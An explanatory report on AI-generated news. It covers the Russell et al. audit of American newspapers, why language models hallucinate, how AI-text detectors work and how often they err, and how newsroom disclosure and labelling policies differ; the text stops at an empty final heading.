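# AI-generated news: disclosure, labelling, verification and the law

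## What is AI-generated news, and how can it deceive?

AI-generated news is journalism, or text presented as journalism, whose wording comes wholly or mainly from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Newspapers and websites now publish it alongside articles that people write with some help from the same software. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through a detector, which is software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. It flagged about 9% of them. Critics complain that readers aren't told when AI wrote an article and, separately, that such articles contain invented facts.

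### From templates to language models

Software wrote news long before language models existed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), the practice began in weather forecasting almost fifty years earlier. One early program took the output of a forecasting model, ranked the figures by importance and reported them using about eighty stock phrases. Financial agencies such as Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg have long automatically extracted figures from company press releases and inserted them into templates, because their clients pay for speed. StatsMonkey, a Northwestern University project, turned baseball statistics into match reports.

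The more elaborate of these programs collect the data, use statistics to find unusual events, rank those events, and arrange them by rules that journalists and engineers wrote beforehand. For a baseball story, the rules have to specify that the team with the most runs wins, even if the other team had more hits. OpenNews' *Choose Your Own Mad Libs* compares the method to the children's game in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made story. The reporter who wrote the article used the method to draft more than a million words in a month.

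The Associated Press, the American news agency, made the method famous when it began automating its stories on quarterly company results in July 2014. Output rose from about 300 stories a quarter to more than 3,000. Lou Ferrara, then a managing editor at the agency, said the error rate fell from 7% to about 1%. The agency's story on Apple's results of January 2015 ended with a line saying that software had generated it and naming the data supplier.

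Template programs make mistakes, but the cause can usually be traced. In July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had more than doubled, because the program had not accounted for a seven-for-one stock split. Two months earlier the Los Angeles Times had published reports of three Californian earthquakes that never happened. Its earthquake program, Quakebot, had drafted them from false alerts by the US Geological Survey, whose sensors had picked up tremors from Japan and Alaska, and an editor had approved them without checking. Template programs cannot make up quotations, because they only fill in blanks with the data they are given.

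A template program can also cover only subjects for which someone keeps a table of figures. Language models removed that limit because they can write a story on any subject from a press release, a transcript or a one-line request. In September 2020, the Guardian published an essay that its editors had assembled from the output of an early model, GPT-3. In October 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) described a business news site where one person produced more than fifty stories a day.

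### Why language models invent facts

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, engineers adjust the program until its output statistically resembles an enormous body of existing text. The resulting model produces likely text and has no list of true statements to consult, so it can give the wrong date for somebody's birthday in a sentence that seems just as plausible as the correct one. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods "hallucinations".

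In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different, incorrect title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

Kalai and colleagues explain why models produce false statements by distinguishing facts that follow a pattern from facts that don't. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing ten thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. Any language model can sort statements into true and false by counting as true those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes.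 The proof assumes that the model fits its training text well and that false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. Where there is no pattern to learn, sorting is guesswork, so the model will produce false statements. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

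News is full of arbitrary facts, such as the count in a vote, the name of a witness or the words a minister used on Thursday. The latest of these are not in the model's training text.

The proof does not make hallucination inevitable, because a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to benchmarks, most of which award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with one chance in ten of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who tune their models for high scores are tuning them to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes hallucination to the people who rate answers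 during training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses eight-tenths of a point on average. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built on that principle at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test consists of 6,000 factual questions, which models answer without access to search, and models are told that declining is better than answering wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, including those it declined. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on the market, had a rate of 59% in November 2026. This means that when Astra lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. It does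 not mean that 59% of all its answers are false, because the rate excludes the questions it gets right.

Not all strong models hallucinate at high rates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a rate of 4.2% for Google's model on the same benchmark. No model is likely to reach zero, though. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input.

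Reporters normally give the model documents to work from, which this test forbids. That should help, but a model can still make mistakes about text it has been given. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. In a newsroom, a model could make a similar mistake by summarising a speech and putting quotation marks around the summary.

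### AI-generated, AI-assisted and mixed text

*AI-generated* text is text whose wording comes wholly or mainly from a language model. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper, the *Argonaut*, made up entirely of such text. Its reporters were AI personas, and there was no trace of real staff. One of its articles on retail advises businesses to "remain adaptable to thrive in this ever-changing commercial landscape".

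*AI-assisted* text is written by a person who used AI for part of the work, such as editing, translating or summarising. One example is *Mark Carney Becomes Prime Minister*, Senat's report on the Canadian election, from a Haitian news site. In a note at the top, the site tells English readers that AI helped to translate the report from French, that the editorial team reviewed the translation and that the French version is authoritative. Software may well have chosen most of the English words, so the border with AI-generated text is not sharp. The article counts as AI-assisted because a person had already written the story.

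A *mixed* text is one in which a detector finds both human-written and AI-written passages. In one Washington Post advice column, Pangram, the detector that Russell and colleagues used, marked part of the reply to a reader's letter about loneliness and family trouble as AI-written. The result does not show whether the columnist asked a model for a draft or wrote every line and let software smooth a few of them, which would make the column AI-assisted as well as mixed. Russell and colleagues do not guess which happened, and they warn that a detector's output does not settle who wrote a text.

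An article classified as human-written may still contain AI-written text. Pangram classified a Calexico Chronicle article as human-written, but a quotation in it looked AI-written, and the reporter had probably received it in that form.

### Hidden origin, honest error and deliberate falsehood

Suppose the council of Alder Bridge, an imaginary town, votes four to three on a Tuesday night to close the public swimming pool. Nobody from the local news site attends. On Wednesday the editor pastes the minutes into a language model, checks each of the six paragraphs it writes against the minutes, and publishes them under a staff reporter's name.

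Every fact about the pool is right, and the problem is a *hidden origin*. Readers come away with true beliefs about the vote but also believe, falsely, that a reporter sat through the meeting and would have noticed whatever the minutes left out. How much this matters is open to dispute, since one might say that readers come for the facts and that no newspaper announces it used a spellchecker. But Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 76% of Americans thought it important to know whether AI wrote what they were reading, and some editors are equally strict. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the Australian site Crikey, which took down a series of articles because the writer had breached its AI policy by using ChatGPT in editing.

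Suppose the editor of the Alder Bridge site has less time and gives the AI the same minutes. The draft quotes a councillor, Ruth Amberley, calling the closure "a heartbreaking night for families", but the minutes record only that she voted against it. The editor likes the line and leaves it in. This is an *honest error* because the site meant to be accurate but published something false.

In April 2026 the New York Times published a false quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, about politicians who switch parties. The Times later admitted, in a note that CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reproduces, that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked. According to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation remained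 uncorrected from 14 April to 1 May. A worse case followed in Denmark a month later. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), the daily Berlingske published invented quotations, passages and people in an article about an expert report on drinking water. Berlingske suspended the journalist for misusing an AI tool. An outside consultant then checked the journalist's other articles since the new year and found no more errors of that kind, and the journalist returned to work.

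Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the flagged articles and 5 of the others. AI may not account for the whole gap, because the flagged articles come disproportionately from small local papers, which may have fewer people to catch mistakes.

Suppose, finally, that the council never discussed the pool. Someone who knows this asks a language model for a report, with quotations, that the council has secretly sold the pool to the mayor's brother. They publish it on a website that looks like a local newspaper but has no newsroom, to earn advertising money or to hurt the mayor before an election. This is *deliberate falsehood*. People can do it without AI, but AI makes it cheaper. It can also appear in an established publication. In April 2023 the German magazine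 Die Aktuelle printed an AI-generated "interview" with Michael Schumacher, the former racing driver, who had not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. The cover carried the words "deceptively real", and the magazine disclosed the use of AI at the end of the article.

One text can fall under two of these headings if the contributor deceives on purpose and the editors publish it by honest mistake. For example, the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. According to Tobitt, the outlet suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a different name.

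The problems are worth separating because solving one can leave another in place. A label, meaning a notice on the article that AI wrote it, would fix the hidden origin in Alder Bridge. On the version with Amberley's quotation, the label would be accurate but the quotation would still be false. Checking the copy against the minutes would remove the quotation but leave the origin hidden. Whoever invented the sale of the pool has no reason to label the article or check it.

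### The institutions in play

Publishers face several kinds of rules and oversight. A newsroom's own policy sets rules for its staff and contributors, such as the New York Times' ban on freelancers submitting material that generative AI has produced or altered. An industry code sets standards that many publishers adopt. A press council, which the news industry sets up, rules on complaints that a publisher has broken such a code. Under certification, an outside assessor examines an outlet's practices and lets it display a mark if it passes. A labour contract between a publisher and a union can limit how management uses AI in journalists' work, and gives the union grounds to object if management breaks it. The law binds publishers whether or not they agreed to it, and courts and regulators can enforce it with orders, damages or fines.

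Disclosure, labelling, verification and the law differ in whom they reach and in the consequences for someone who ignores them. Each should be judged by which problem it can reduce: undisclosed AI use, honest error or deliberate falsehood.

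## How much published news is written with AI, and is it disclosed?

Most AI-written news articles carry no label, so researchers have to use the wording of articles to infer how much news AI writes. Russell and colleagues released the largest such audit of newspapers in October 2025.

The study started from a list of 6,175 American newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that were reachable and had a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, it checked the feeds about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, for a total of 186,507. Pangram, an AI detector, labelled 5.2% of these AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, which together make 9.1%, or 17,059 articles. The sample leans towards local papers and leaves out those that exist only in print, so 9.1% is not an exact figure for American newspapers as a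 whole.

### Where the AI text appears

Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. A minority of heavy users of AI pulls up the average for smaller papers. Across 750 of them, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5%, but the median was 2.9%, not far above the 1.8% median at larger papers. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019, and Russell and colleagues could match them to only about half of the articles.

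Ownership seems to matter more than size. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at two chains of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post. Chains also differ in what they use AI for. Pangram flagged 81% of weather articles at Advance Publications and 38% of sports articles at CherryRoad. Boone used AI across topics, with 68% of its science and technology articles and 56% of its lifestyle articles flagged. These differences look more like the result of company decisions than of individual reporters' habits.

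Across all papers, weather had the highest share of flagged articles at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. Crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%) were near the bottom. Some of the weather flags may come from template programs like those that wrote forecasts decades before ChatGPT.

The widest gap is between languages. Pangram flagged 8.0% of the English articles and 31.0% of the rest, most of which were in Spanish. Small bilingual papers may translate their own stories with software, which could lead Pangram to flag human-written work. To test this, Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles, a third of them human-written, into twelve languages and ran Pangram again. In Spanish, Pangram's label changed from human to AI for 4 articles and from AI to human for 32. Translation therefore hid AI use more often than it caused false flags,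 though they tried only one translation model.

AI text at the three big national papers appears mostly on the opinion pages. The table gives the shares Russell and colleagues found for June to September 2025, counting AI-generated and mixed text together.

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | Other articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
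| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

In a larger collection of 44,803 opinion pieces from the same papers, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Guest writers account for most of the flagged pieces. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Guests work outside the newsroom and mostly without its editors, so a paper can keep AI out of its reporting and still publish it in guest opinion pieces. Nearly all the flagged pieces were mixed, which is consistent with a chatbot either polishing a human draft or writing half the piece.

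### Who tells the reader

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, for disclosure of AI use. Seven authors and 12 publishers disclosed it. An earlier version of the check, which still appears in their July 2026 conference abstract, found five disclosures in 100 articles, a similar rate.

The figure for publishers counts general AI policies posted anywhere on a newspaper's website, not notices on individual articles. Russell and colleagues write in the text that only 12 of the 200 newspapers have any public policy on AI, but their table lists 12 that allow AI, 2 that ban it and 186 with no public policy. The figure in the text probably excludes the bans. The two newspapers with bans, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, each had a flagged article in the sample, so either somebody broke the rule or the detector was wrong.

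The share of AI use that is improperly hidden may be lower than the 96.5% implied by 7 disclosures in 200 articles. About 43% of all flagged articles are mixed, and some of those may involve only light editing, which Russell and colleagues accept a newspaper might reasonably allow without a notice. Taking one article per newspaper also gives little weight to a chain that discloses AI use in many articles, as Advance does for its weather reports. But even if the true rate of disclosure were several times higher, most readers of AI text would still not be told.

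The heaviest users were no more open about their AI use. Russell and colleagues picked ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles, nearly all of them with long careers, and collected 20,132 of their articles going back to before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged almost none from before November 2022, but the share rose to 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. For one reporter, it flagged 519 of the 576 articles from 2025. None of the ten told readers, and none replied to the researchers' questions about it. Because the researchers chose these ten for their flagged articles, the results show how heavily a reporter can use AI, not how much the average reporter does.

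### Do AI-written articles contain more errors?

The audit found invented claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human-written, which is the strongest evidence that undisclosed AI text harms readers as well as offending them. The errors include a claim in the Los Angeles Sentinel that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. The Suncoast News quoted members of a county board in words that mostly do not appear in the meeting transcript, the same mistake as Ruth Amberley's invented line in the Alder Bridge example. The Advocate-Messenger said in an article about its own history that it printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

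If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in a billion tries. But Russell and colleagues did not match the two groups by newspaper or topic, so thin staffing at the papers that use AI most may account for part of the gap. A fair test would compare each flagged article with a human-written one on a similar subject from the same paper. Nobody has run that test, but I would guess that the gap would shrink and not vanish, since invented quotations are a typical language-model error.

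Invented claims were about eight times as common in the AI-generated sample as in the human-written one. If the samples are typical, about 4,000 of the roughly 9,800 articles labelled AI-generated contain an invented claim, compared with about 8,500 of the roughly 170,000 labelled human-written. People would therefore have written most of the articles with false claims in that summer's newspapers, because they still wrote most of the articles. The 8,500 is very rough because the human sample had only five errors, but checking only AI copy would miss a lot of false news.

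### How a detector works, and how often it is wrong

Everything above depends on Pangram, a program that cuts an article into segments and uses a neural network to estimate the probability that AI wrote each one. It then combines the probabilities into one score and one label. The network learned from examples of human and AI writing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, Pangram's makers also search for human texts that the network gets wrong and train it on those, a method called "hard-negative mining".

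GPTZero, a rival detector, relies on two measures, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity is how surprising a text's word choices are, and burstiness is how much that surprise varies through the text. Language models tend to write evenly predictable prose, so text that scores low on both looks like AI. Neither method finds a definitive mark of AI writing, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a detector's score as a noisy measurement of something nobody can observe directly.

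A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it misses. Raising the threshold, the level of certainty at which the detector flags a text, reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Short texts are hard to classify at any threshold. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai all lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

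Estimates of Pangram's false positive rate are all small, though they differ by a factor of a hundred. The company reports about 0.001% on news. An outside audit, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on the 5,029 opinion pieces in their collection published before December 2022. Practically all of these must be human-written, because ChatGPT was released at the very end of November. Pangram flagged 5 of them, or 0.10%, with a plausible range from 0.04% to 0.23%.

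If Pangram's false positive rate is 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 170 of the roughly 170,000 articles that people wrote, which is about 1% of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged. At the top of the range for that rate, it would wrongly flag about 390, or a little over 2% of the flagged articles. False positives could account for the whole 9.1% only if the rate were about ninety times higher than the one Russell and colleagues measured.

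This check is limited because it used opinion pieces from three national papers. These are polished essays and may be easier to recognise as human than a school sports report or an obituary in a weekly. Russell and colleagues also argue that Pangram has no bias towards particular topics, because its flags were spread evenly across topics in 2022 and unevenly in 2025. But the five flags in 2022 are too few to show a pattern, and the opinion pages contain hardly any weather reports, the topic where such bias would matter most.

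Detectors also miss some AI text, which lowers the estimate. Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on AI passages and on 495 human passages from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The detectors caught nearly all the AI passages written from a simple prompt. When Epoch gave the model five passages by a real author and asked it to imitate the style, Pangram missed 30 of the 297 resulting passages, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53. None of the passages was news, but a reporter who gives a chatbot five old stories and asks for a sixth is doing roughly what Epoch did.

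One can correct for both errors at once. Let *p* be the true share of AI-written articles, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The detector will then flag *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all articles. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction. With 9.1% flagged, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, *p* is 9.0 divided by 89.9, or about 10%. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied the same correction to Pangram's labels on scientific papers, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Russell and colleagues report the uncorrected share, which on these assumptions is slightly too low.

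To check Pangram's results against another detector, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the human articles but only 392 of the AI ones. The researchers attribute the 108 disagreements on the AI articles to differences in how the two programs treat mixed text. This is hard to accept in full, because Pangram had not labelled any of those articles mixed, and the researchers counted a "mixed" result from GPTZero as AI. GPTZero must therefore have labelled all 108 as human.

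If the sample is typical, using GPTZero instead of Pangram would reclassify thousands of articles but leave the overall share close to 9.1%. About 2,100 articles would change from AI-generated to human-written, and about 3,400 would change the other way. The 3,400 is extrapolated from ten articles, so it is a very rough estimate.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose language models judge whether AI wrote each of 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's labels matched those of the latest version of the AI detector Pangram on 97.6% of them. Gemini 4 Carbon's matched on 95.5%, but it labelled as human about 41 of the 188 articles that Pangram had labelled AI.

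FE News lists four of the audit's authors, including co-founder Max Spero, as working at Pangram, which sells the detection tool the audit used. The company gains if people believe that hidden AI text is common and that its product can find it, so independent evidence is important. Jabarian and Imas provide some, as does Epoch AI, although Epoch tested a later version of Pangram than the one in the audit. The audit's 9.1% estimate holds up reasonably well against this evidence.

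### How often a single accusation is false

Even with a low false positive rate, a detector can be wrong about many of the articles it flags if few of the articles it checks contain AI text.

If AI writes 0.5% of a newspaper's articles, a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.1% of human text will still produce many false accusations. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 45 of the 50 written by AI and wrongly flag about 10 of the 9,950 written by people. An editor who acted on all 55 flags would wrongly accuse a writer about 18% of the time. If AI wrote a tenth of the articles, the same detector would produce 900 correct flags and 9 false ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be wrong.

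Pangram flagged 0.71% of the national papers' articles outside the opinion pages. If its false positive rate there is 0.1%, as Russell and colleagues measured on the same three papers' old opinion pieces, about one flag in seven is wrong. At the same rate, about one flag in 45 would be wrong on the opinion pages, where Pangram flagged 4.56% of pieces. A newspaper that is careful to limit AI writing therefore has the most reason to doubt a flag, but it is also the kind of newspaper most likely to check.

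A second opinion from a person helps if that person often uses AI for writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), an earlier experiment that shares three authors with the audit, had people judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated. Those who rarely used AI did badly but were confident in their answers. The majority vote of five people who often used it for writing and editing was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. Few newsrooms could have five such readers check every doubtful article, though they might manage it before dismissing someone.

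### Later counts and other countries

In June 2026, Russell and colleagues added articles up to 12 June of that year to their website, AI News Audit (2025), and scored the whole collection again with a newer version of Pangram. They gave no new overall percentage. In a November 2026 set that Desai and colleagues used, Pangram labelled 188 of 1,000 articles AI, about twice the earlier rate. This can't show that AI use has doubled, because Desai and colleagues assembled the set to compare detectors and do not describe it as a random sample.

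*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a separate American study that ran several AI-text detectors on more than 40,000 news articles. That study also found the steepest rise in AI text at local outlets, along with college newspapers. AI text was more common in introductions than in conclusions.

*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) is the only audit from elsewhere that gives a figure. It trained a classifier on Turkish news and applied it to random samples from three outlets for each year from 2023 to 2026. It estimated that AI had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of the items, with no clear rise over the period. I doubt that this measures much, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2–3% of human-written articles would give about the same figure every year even if no Turkish journalists used AI.

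The share of articles written with AI is far higher on the web as a whole than in newspapers, where it is around a tenth. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the marketing firm Graphite, which sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles. By that count, about half of new ones have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025.

### What journalists say they do

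Journalists report using AI far more than audits of their articles suggest. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations firms, surveyed nearly 900 journalists for a March 2026 report (BriefGlance, *Journalism's New Paradox*, 2026). It found that 82% used at least one AI tool, up from 77% a year earlier (Media Minute, *Tool Of The Trade*, 2026). Cision, a similar company, surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 markets in January and February (RBR, *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption*, 2026). Only a fifth said they did not use AI, down from a third the year before (Abramo, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*, 2026). The figure is lower in Australia, where Medianet found that 54% of journalists used AI and 93% worried about its effect on the quality of journalism.

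These surveys cover only people who chose to answer, and they count any use of AI. A reporter who has software transcribe an interview or suggest a headline counts as a user, even though the article will contain no AI prose for a detector to find. In the audit by Russell and colleagues, only 1,453 of 34,608 writers, about 4%, had any AI-flagged work. They also cite a survey of more than 200 journalists, mostly in poorer countries, in which over half used AI to edit and about a third used it to write text directly. Much of the editing would pass as human, because Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the changes pass a threshold. Detectors therefore miss most of what journalists do with AI, and readers would learn of it only if the journalist disclosed it.

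## What do newsrooms disclose, and how are the labels made?

Newsrooms largely decide for themselves whether to tell readers about their use of AI. According to *Who has to say it was AI?*, from the Media and Journalism Research Center, EU law doesn't require them to publish an AI policy. Most outlets that do publish one promise that a journalist will be responsible for every story and that readers will be told about any important use of AI. But outlets define "important" differently, so the same article could be labelled at one and not at another.

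### Six policies

The Associated Press updated its standards on 23 July 2026. Its journalists may use AI to summarise documents, transcribe, translate, fix grammar and suggest headlines or story summaries, but they must review and edit the output. They may not use generative AI to create, alter or enhance news photographs. AP calls for disclosure where generative AI plays "a material role" in published content, but its announcement does not define that phrase. AP's previous guidance let staff experiment with Spanish translations, summaries and headlines, as America's Newspapers reported in *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. That guidance was easier to apply because it called for a notice only on the translations.

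The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), a public broadcaster, loosened its AI rules in the same month. Koskie's *ABC will trial using AI for journalism* (2026) describes a shift from its earlier caution. Staff may use AI for research, transcription and preparing copy. ABU's *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026) describes a trial in which AI turns regional radio bulletins into web articles, which several layers of editors then review. Cyber Daily, an Australian technology news site, reports that the ABC will tell audiences about AI when its use "could materially affect their understanding" of the content.

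Under a clause The Guardian adopted in 2023, reproduced in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*, journalists should not use AI to generate text or images for direct insertion into published work. Exceptions need a senior editor's approval and a clear notice on the article. The March 2026 revision still requires senior approval for significant uses and openness with readers, according to Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI*. Staff must also complete AI training, as *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* reports. The Guardian's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) is part of the staff's terms of employment, and readers can base complaints on it.

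Axios, an American news site, does not publish text written by generative AI. Its head of standards, Eileen O'Reilly, told CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that AI may help with data visualisations and may suggest a stronger headline or a description of an image, which reporters then edit. The site needs no label for AI text while the ban lasts, and O'Reilly promises to be open about any change. Some small papers are equally strict. *Traverse City Business News*, in Michigan, compares AI to an intern in its *AI policy* and does not use it on the final copy.

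The New England Times, a local Australian outlet, allows the use of AI to produce stories and images. An editor must review and approve everything, and when AI has played a "meaningful role", the outlet discloses it in a note at the foot of the story.

Business Insider has the loosest rules of the six. In a September 2025 memo obtained by the media newsletter Status, the editor-in-chief told journalists to treat AI like any other tool. They may also use it to draft stories, possibly without telling readers, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*.

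### The same three articles under every policy

The table applies each policy to three cases from Alder Bridge, the imaginary town whose council voted to close its swimming pool. In the first, a reporter writes the story and AI writes a three-sentence summary to go above it. In the second, AI translates the reporter's story into Spanish and a Spanish-speaking editor corrects the translation. In the third, the reporter sits through the meeting, gives AI the notes, and checks and edits its draft. Most of the policies do not address these cases by name, so the table shows the most likely reading of each policy.

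| Outlet | AI summary above a human story | AI translation | AI draft from a reporter's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Allowed, probably no label | Allowed, probably with a label | Not a listed use; would need a label |
| ABC | Allowed, probably no label | Label only if it could affect understanding | Label only if it could affect understanding |
| The Guardian | Senior approval and a label | Senior approval and a label | Senior approval and a label, unless the reporter rewrites it |
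| Axios | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| New England Times | Unclear | Probably a label | Label |
| Business Insider | Probably allowed, no label required | Probably allowed, no label required | Allowed, no label required |

How a three-sentence AI summary is classified depends on the policy. AP lists summaries alongside headlines and spelling as minor help, while the Guardian's clause treats them as AI text inserted into published journalism. AP's approach makes sense given how short summaries are, but many readers will read only the summary, so a mistake there could mislead more people than one in the tenth paragraph.

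Publishers are firmest about labelling translations. The BBC told the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, that it would be open about AI translation in news (EBU, 2025). Yet in a survey by Trusting News, an American group that advises newsrooms, translation was the only use of AI for which fewer than half of respondents rated disclosure "extremely important".

The outlets differ most over the draft because their policies measure different things. The ABC's threshold concerns the effect on the reader. If the draft is accurate, a reader understands the council vote just as well as if the reporter had written it, so the ABC could leave out the label. The New England Times' threshold concerns AI's share in the work, and writing the first version is a meaningful role. An outlet would choose the ABC's test to prevent false beliefs about the pool, and the New England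 Times' test to prevent false beliefs about who wrote the article.

In *AI transparency in journalism*, Schell (2024) found the same spread in the policies of 13 media organisations. The German magazine Der Spiegel required disclosure when AI played a significant role, and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk when content was largely automated. The news agency dpa required it only for content that AI had generated on its own, and the Dutch agency ANP left the decision to its editors. Der Spiegel would therefore label the Alder Bridge draft, while dpa could drop the label once the reporter had edited it.

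### Making a label

Someone must first decide that an article needs a label. At the Guardian in Britain, only the editor-in-chief, the deputy editor, the managing editor and the executive editors for news and features can approve an exception. At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets monthly to examine AI tools before approving them, but it does not control the notice on a particular story. Whatever the procedure, the person who used the AI is often the only one who knows. An editor who receives clean copy has no reason to ask, so the label depends on the reporter volunteering the information.

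Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* offers a disclosure template with blanks for the tool, the task it performed, the checks staff made and what the tool allowed the newsroom to do. The template ends with a link to the outlet's AI policy. For the version of the Alder Bridge story in which nobody went to the meeting, the disclosure might read: "In this story, we used a chatbot to help us turn the council's minutes into an article. An editor checked every fact against the minutes. This allowed us to cover a meeting we could not attend."

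That is far more informative than "AI-assisted", which could describe anything from a spellcheck to a whole article. But a careless newsroom could fill in the template's blank about checking as easily as a careful one. Newsrooms could also use the blank for benefits to advertise a little. Trusting News recommends cautious language in general policies, such as "we typically" instead of "we always". This protects an outlet from breaking its word, but readers can hardly hold it to such a promise.

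Nordic publishers have proposed a shorter wording, in which an outlet says it created an item "with the support of" AI. The phrase reminds readers that the article went through an editorial process. Schell objects that it would be misleading on an AI-generated illustration, where the software did nearly all the work. It would also mislead readers of a news story that an editor had only skimmed.

Where a newsroom puts the notice affects who sees it. The New England Times puts it at the foot of the article, where a reader who stops halfway will miss it. The Haitian site Senat put its translation note at the top. The Guardian's clause requires a signal on the article itself, so a general policy page is not enough. Schell found that a few guidelines specified a byline, text box or endnote, but most gave no such instructions.

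An outlet can offer both a short label and a full explanation by putting the explanation behind a click. This approach comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from. Readers first see a small sign and can then open further layers of detail. Schell's employer, the Austrian news agency APA, already has a box of information about each article that readers can show or hide. The drawback, Schell concedes, is that readers have to seek out the information.

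The last layer is usually a link to the outlet's general policy, but few of the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked had a public AI policy. A published policy may also be only part of the rules. In the CJR guide, Anika Collier Navaroli, a policy specialist at Columbia Journalism School, advises newsrooms to distinguish the policy they publish from more detailed internal rules. A reader who follows the link may therefore learn the outlet's general principles but not whether the reporter was allowed to use AI for a draft.

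### Labelling by who made the decisions

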